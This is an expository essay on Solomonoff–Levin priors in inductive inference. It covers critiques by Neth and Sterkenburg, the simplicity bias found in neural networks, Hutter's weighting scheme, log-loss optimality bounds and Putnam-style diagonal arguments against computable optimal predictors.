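Critics also object that nobody can use a Solomonoff–Levin prior, because no program can compute it. Defenders usually answer that a program can approximate it, for instance by running each input for a limited time. Neth argues that they cannot combine this answer with the claim that different Solomonoff–Levin priors converge, because the approximations need not converge to one another.

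A usable approximation must be a computable measure. By Putnam's argument, every computable measure ρ gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Another approximation ρ′ may give that sequence positive probability. Then ρ and ρ′ disagree about what is possible, and the theorems that guarantee eventual agreement no longer apply. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart (2018), which implies that ρ′ must give positive probability to a future in which the same evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement.

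Neth illustrates the failure with the uniform measure and the measure that puts all its probability on the sequence 000… If the data are all 0s, the uniform measure always gives the next 0 a probability of 1/2, while the other measure always gives it a probability of 1. Neither looks like a serious approximation of Solomonoff's predictor. But Sterkenburg observes that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation of it if we choose the machine and the limits on the calculation suitably.

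A defender could allow only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero, but these would all rule out some of the same computable sequences before any data came in. That is a substantive assumption about the world, and the universal prior was supposed to assume only computability.

Neth also considers the reply that the uncomputable prior expresses an agent's real beliefs and the approximation is just a tool for calculating with it. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma if anyone could adopt an uncomputable prior. But it seems plausible that a physical agent, whether a person or an AI system, can only represent and act on a computable one. If so, the approximation is the agent's actual prior, and the influence of the chosen machine may never fade.

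### A simplicity bias in neural networks

Researchers trying to explain why neural networks do well on new data have taken an interest in Solomonoff's theory. In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg discusses *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard and colleagues, 2025), which studies networks that learn Boolean functions. These functions assign a 0 or a 1 to each string of input bits. A network with randomly set parameters computes some function f, and the probability P(f) of getting f this way serves as a prior over functions.

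Mingard and colleagues found that P(f) is higher for simpler functions and roughly follows 2^-K̃(f), where K̃ is a complexity measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens a string by exploiting repeated passages. They use K̃ in place of Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute. They report that other complexity measures give similar results, and that the prior hardly depends on the distribution from which they draw the parameters. This last finding is an observation about particular networks and does not follow from Sterkenburg's theorem, because changing the source of bits for a fixed universal machine generally changes the prior.

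They argue that if the network's bias matches the simplicity of structured data, this would help explain why networks generalize so well. They claim only an "interesting qualitative similarity" to Solomonoff induction, because in both cases the prior includes every hypothesis and gives simpler ones exponentially more weight. They suggest that future work explore the formal arguments that Solomonoff induction is optimal.

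Sterkenburg calls the finding interesting and possibly significant, but he objects to treating the network's prior as a stand-in for a single universal simplicity prior, because every computable predictor favours what is short under some method of description. For any computable measure μ, coding theory provides a description of each string x that is about −log₂ μ(x) bits long, so strings that are more probable under μ have shorter descriptions. For the bent coin, each 1 takes about 0.58 bits and each 0 about 1.58 bits, so strings with many 1s count as simple. Saying that a predictor prefers simplicity is therefore uninformative unless we specify the method of description.

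Mingard and colleagues measure simplicity with Lempel–Ziv compression. This method dates from the 1970s and was not designed to fit their networks, so the match between the two is a real discovery about the networks' bias. For Sterkenburg, the next step is to find out which kinds of data this bias is appropriate for.

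## The prior as a weighted mixture, and what "universal" means

Sterkenburg prefers to describe the Solomonoff–Levin priors without coin flips or input lengths, simply as weighted sums of semimeasures. He reads each sum as a Bayesian mixture, in which the semicomputable semimeasures ν_1, ν_2, ν_3 and so on are hypotheses about the source of the data. He also calls these hypotheses effective, and the prior is

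λ_U(y) = Σ_i W(i) ν_i(y).

The weights W(i) are positive and semicomputable, and they add up to at most 1. Each expresses a degree of belief in a hypothesis before any data. After each bit, Bayes' rule multiplies every weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that bit, and rescales the weights. Suppose there were only two hypotheses, a fair coin and a coin that lands on 1 two times out of three, with equal weights. After five 1s in a row, the second coin would have about 81% of the weight.

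### Mixtures and dominating semimeasures

Wood and colleagues proved that these mixtures are exactly the Solomonoff–Levin priors. Previously, researchers knew only that the two agree up to a constant factor. The proof excludes the probability of the empty string, on which the definitions differ. Wood and colleagues also found that the class of these mixtures is strictly smaller than the class of all semicomputable semimeasures that dominate every other one.

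The difference lies in the probability that a semimeasure loses. For every string x, the list of hypotheses includes one that writes x and stops. This hypothesis has positive weight, so every mixture loses some probability at every string. Wood and colleagues give a lower bound on the fraction lost. For each universal machine U there is a constant c > 0 such that for every string x of length n,

(λ_U(x) − λ_U(x0) − λ_U(x1)) / λ_U(x) ≥ c · 2^-K(n),

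where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number n and stops. The proof uses a short program that reads a description of n, runs whatever input follows until it has written n bits, and stops. Every input that makes U write x therefore has a counterpart, longer by K(n) bits plus a constant, that makes U write x and nothing more. Since K(n) is at most about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n, the bound shrinks slowly, roughly like 1/(n (log₂ n)²).

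The counterexample starts with any dominating semimeasure δ. A second semimeasure δ′ gives the strings 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each, and gives every longer string half its probability under δ. It still dominates everything δ dominates, because it gives every string at least half its probability under δ. But δ′ cannot be a universal mixture, because the probabilities a universal mixture gives to 0 and 1 sum to less than 1.

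Solomonoff's convergence theorem requires only dominance, so δ′ has the same guarantee of good predictions as the Solomonoff–Levin priors. But no universal machine produces δ′ from fair coin flips, and by Sterkenburg's theorem, none produces it from any other continuous computable source. Wood and colleagues leave open whether the narrower class of Solomonoff–Levin priors has any advantage for induction.

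### Hutter's choice of weights

A hypothesis with more weight takes less time to learn. Hutter (2003) illustrates this with a betting game in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*. A dealer has two dice, one with two black and four white faces and the other with four black and two white, and chooses between them by a fixed rule, such as using the first die whenever the next digit of π is 7. Each bet costs $3 and returns $5 if the player names the right colour. A player who knew the rule would make 33 cents a round on average. A player who bets using a mixture has a positive expected profit after at most 330 × ln(1/w) rounds, where w is the weight of the true hypothesis. Halving the weight adds about 229 rounds to this bound.

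We would therefore like every hypothesis to have a large weight, but the weights can add up to at most 1. Hutter's compromise is W(i) = 2^-K(i). These weights form a universal weight function, meaning that for any other semicomputable weights V there is a constant c > 0 such that 2^-K(i) ≥ c · V(i) for all i. If a short program generates V, c is not very small. Hutter's weights thus give nearly the best bounds for every hypothesis at once. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), Hutter adds that for most sources no predictor can avoid making a number of errors proportional to K.

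In the 2017 paper, Sterkenburg shows that this argument does not single out any prior. He first fixes one list of hypotheses for all the priors. The list must be acceptable, meaning it comes from a list of all monotone machines by taking ν_i = λ_(M_i). Any two acceptable lists contain the same hypotheses in a different order, and a program can translate between them. Proposition 3 states that every Solomonoff–Levin prior is a mixture over any acceptable list, with computable weights that add up to exactly 1.

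To obtain such weights, Sterkenburg first gives each hypothesis a computable weight no larger than its original one. The leftover part of the mixture, once rescaled, is a semicomputable semimeasure and therefore already on the list. Adding weight to that hypothesis restores the original prior. Any remaining weight goes to the hypothesis that gives every string probability zero, which leaves the mixture unchanged.

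Proposition 4 also relies on the fact that the list contains mixtures of its own members. Let ν_k be the mixture with Hutter's weights, and suppose that a prior gives it the weight W′(k). Then

W′(k) ν_k = Σ_i W′(k) 2^-K(i) ν_i,

so we can take this weight away from ν_k and spread it over all the hypotheses in proportion to 2^-K(i). The new weights are

W(i) = W′(i) + W′(k) 2^-K(i) for i ≠ k, and W(k) = W′(k) 2^-K(k).

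Replacing a mixture inside the prior with its components doesn't change the prior as a function. But every weight is now at least W′(k) times Hutter's weight, so the new weights are universal too. Since we can do this for every Solomonoff–Levin prior, Sterkenburg calls the optimality that Hutter claimed "meaningless".

That verdict is fair if we ignore constant factors, as Hutter's theorem does. But the factor W′(k) can be tiny. If it is 2^-1000, the bound in the dice game guarantees a profit up to 229,000 rounds later than it would with Hutter's weights. Hutter noted that his choice was not unique and that any positive weights give the same distribution up to a constant, though the constant may not be of "acceptable" size. One could still prefer his weights because they keep the constants small. But K depends on the choice of machine, so justifying that preference would again require an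 argument for a particular machine.

### Choosing a machine is choosing a prior

In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), Sterkenburg compares the equivalence of priors and mixtures with a theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. A predictor is exchangeable if it gives the same probability to any two strings with the same numbers of 0s and 1s, such as 110 and 011. De Finetti proved that the exchangeable predictors are exactly the mixtures of distributions for independent tosses of a coin with a fixed bias.

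De Finetti valued the theorem because it let him replace talk of a coin's unknown true probability with a symmetry in our own judgments. Sterkenburg instead takes it to show what an exchangeable predictor assumes about the data. Laplace's rule, for example, is the mixture in which all biases are equally likely. After n bits, n₁ of them 1s, it gives the next 1 a probability of (n₁ + 1)/(n + 2). If the data alternate 010101…, that probability is still exactly 1/2 after a million bits, because the rule doesn't depend on the order of the bits.

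In the same way, someone who predicts with a Solomonoff–Levin prior assumes that the source is effective. Choosing a universal machine then amounts to choosing how much weight to give each effective hypothesis. Solomonoff long considered the dependence on a machine a serious flaw and looked for an objective choice of machine, but in his later writings he treated the choice as a subjective part of the prior information. Carnap, whose inductive logic had inspired Solomonoff, made a similar move in 1952, when he replaced the single confirmation function of his 1950 book with an infinite family.

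### Simplicity or effectiveness

The mixture form also changes how we see the usual argument for Occam's razor. According to that argument, Solomonoff's predictors prefer data that a universal machine can compress, and they are reliable in essentially every case, so a preference for simplicity leads to reliable predictions. Sterkenburg points out that "essentially every case" means every effective source. The predictors are exactly the mixtures that assume an effective source, so the argument shows only that predictors with this assumption are reliable when it is true.

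This is an instance of a general fact called Bayesian consistency. If a mixture gives positive weight to every measure on a countable list, and the data come from one of those measures, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. This holds whether or not the simpler measures have larger weights. For example, suppose a mixture over all coins with a rational bias gives the fair coin a weight of one in a billion and gives half the weight to a bias of 0.4837261. If the coin is fair, the mixture's predictions will still converge to 1/2, but more slowly than if the fair coin had a larger weight. Giving simpler measures more weight speeds up convergence if simple sources are common, but the theorem does not show that they are.

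Sterkenburg grants that effectiveness is a kind of simplicity in the weak sense that it rules out some possibilities, but any assumption does that. Getting a stronger notion of simplicity from effectiveness would require a new argument. Even then, the reliability would come from consistency, which also holds for other assumptions.

### Reliability and optimality

Effectiveness is hard to justify as an assumption about the world. Hutter considers it a weak assumption, because finding a physical system that no program can compute would overturn the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can carry out any possible calculation. But Sterkenburg thinks effectiveness concerns what we can calculate, and sees little reason to impose it on nature. He finds it more plausible as a limit on prediction methods, since we cannot use a method that we cannot calculate.

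His thesis separates two meanings of "universal". A predictor is universally reliable if its predictions converge to the true probabilities whichever computable measure generates the data. It is universally optimal if, on any data, it does not do much worse than any other possible predictor. Optimality requires no assumption about the source of the data. Sterkenburg compares it to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which argued that induction will succeed if any method does, without trying to show that it will succeed.

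To compare predictors on arbitrary data, we can use the log loss. If a predictor gives probability p to the bit that actually comes next, it loses −log₂ p bits. A prediction of 1/2 costs 1 bit and a prediction of 1 costs nothing. Over a whole string x, the losses add up to −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gives to x. A mixture gives x at least W(i) ν_i(x), so its total loss exceeds that of predictor i by at most

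−log₂ W(i).

A predictor with weight 1/1024 can therefore beat the mixture by at most 10 bits in total, however long the string is. If that predictor predicts 1,000 bits perfectly, the mixture loses at most 10 bits, while a predictor that always gives each bit probability 1/2 loses 1,000.

This bound also helps when no computable measure generated the data. For example, Laplace's rule will learn a coin's bias even if no program can compute that number. The rule corresponds to a computable measure, so it is on the list of hypotheses, and the total log loss of a Solomonoff–Levin prior exceeds the rule's by at most a fixed number of bits.

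The guarantee applies only to the total. All 10 bits may come from a single prediction in which the mixture gives the correct bit a probability of 1/1024, and we don't know when that will happen. The mixture also doesn't have to converge on every sequence where another predictor does. If the other predictor converges so slowly that its total loss is infinite, the mixture can stay within 10 bits of it and still make infinitely many bad predictions.

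### Diagonal arguments

If only computable predictors are possible, we would like one that is optimal among them. A mixture over all computable measures satisfies the bound for each one but is not computable. Putnam's 1963 argument against Carnap shows that no such optimal predictor exists. Putnam required that a method of induction be computable and eventually detect every computable pattern. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no predictor can meet both requirements.

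The bit-by-bit construction that ruled out a dominant computable measure also works here. It produces a sequence on which the predictor never converges and incurs more than 700 bits of loss over the first 1,000 bits. Since a program generates the sequence, another computable predictor has zero loss on it.

Levin's move to semicomputable semimeasures seems to avoid this only for the Solomonoff–Levin priors themselves, which dominate that class and also belong to it. A prediction is a ratio of two prior values, λ_U(x1)/λ_U(x). We can approximate both values from below, but their ratio may rise or fall as the approximations improve. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that the predictions are not even semicomputable.

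Sterkenburg has a simpler proof. Suppose a program could approximate the predictions from below. It could then build a sequence by trying longer and longer runs of 1s until it finds one after which the probability of another 1 is above 1/2. An approximation from below is enough to confirm this, and such a run must exist because the predictor is reliable on the sequence 111…. The program writes a 0 after that run, looks for another such run, and repeats this forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gave every 0 in it a probability below 1/2. So the predictor does not converge on this sequence, which contradicts its reliability.

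The predictions are still limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right value, though later guesses may be worse than earlier ones. If we therefore admit all limit-computable predictors as possible, Putnam's argument applies again. A program that could look up whether any given program halts could compute any of these predictors and use the original construction against it.

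| Predictors we regard as possible | Is one of them optimal among them? |
|---|---|
| Computable | No |
| Semicomputable | No |
| Derived from semicomputable semimeasures | Yes, those given by the Solomonoff–Levin priors |
| Limit-computable | No |

The one positive answer depends on identifying the possible methods of prediction with those whose underlying semimeasures are semicomputable. Sterkenburg sees no independent reason to do this, since the predictions themselves need not be semicomputable. If we ask only for reliability, not optimality, he thinks the mixture over computable measures is the better choice because it is no less reliable, loses no probability, and rests on the more natural assumption that the source is a computable measure.

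### An ideal to approximate

Solomonoff suggested in 1997 that algorithmic probability could serve as a "gold standard" for induction even though no program can compute it. Leike and Hutter take a similar view, and they require any theoretical ideal to be at least limit-computable so that we can approximate it with an anytime algorithm. We can stop such an algorithm whenever we like, and its answer will be close to the right one if it has run long enough. The Solomonoff–Levin priors meet this requirement, which is not trivial. Removing the contribution of all programs with finite output would be a natural way to stop the loss of probability, but for some universal machines the resulting prior is no longer limit-computable.

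Sterkenburg compares this defence to the study of ideal rationality in epistemology, where norms that no human could satisfy may still serve as goals. One can limit the number of computation steps and raise the limit as computers improve, and he considers whether progress in machine learning might follow this pattern.

Sterkenburg replies that anyone who makes a prediction has to stop the calculation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, which by Putnam's argument is neither universally reliable nor universally optimal. If no program can make that decision, we cannot use the method after all. So every usable approximation lacks the property that made the prior an ideal. The theory also gives no way to choose which of the infinitely many priors to approximate, or to tell which approximations will predict better in the short run. He thinks the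 remaining advice is little more than to include as many hypotheses as possible.

The log-loss bound supports that advice somewhat, since it also holds for computable mixtures. A mixture that gives equal weights to a million computable predictors is computable, and its total log loss never exceeds that of the best predictor by more than 20 bits. With a billion predictors, the limit rises only to 30 bits, although the calculations take longer. But the same bound holds for any million predictors, so it gives us no reason to choose those with the shortest codes on some universal machine.
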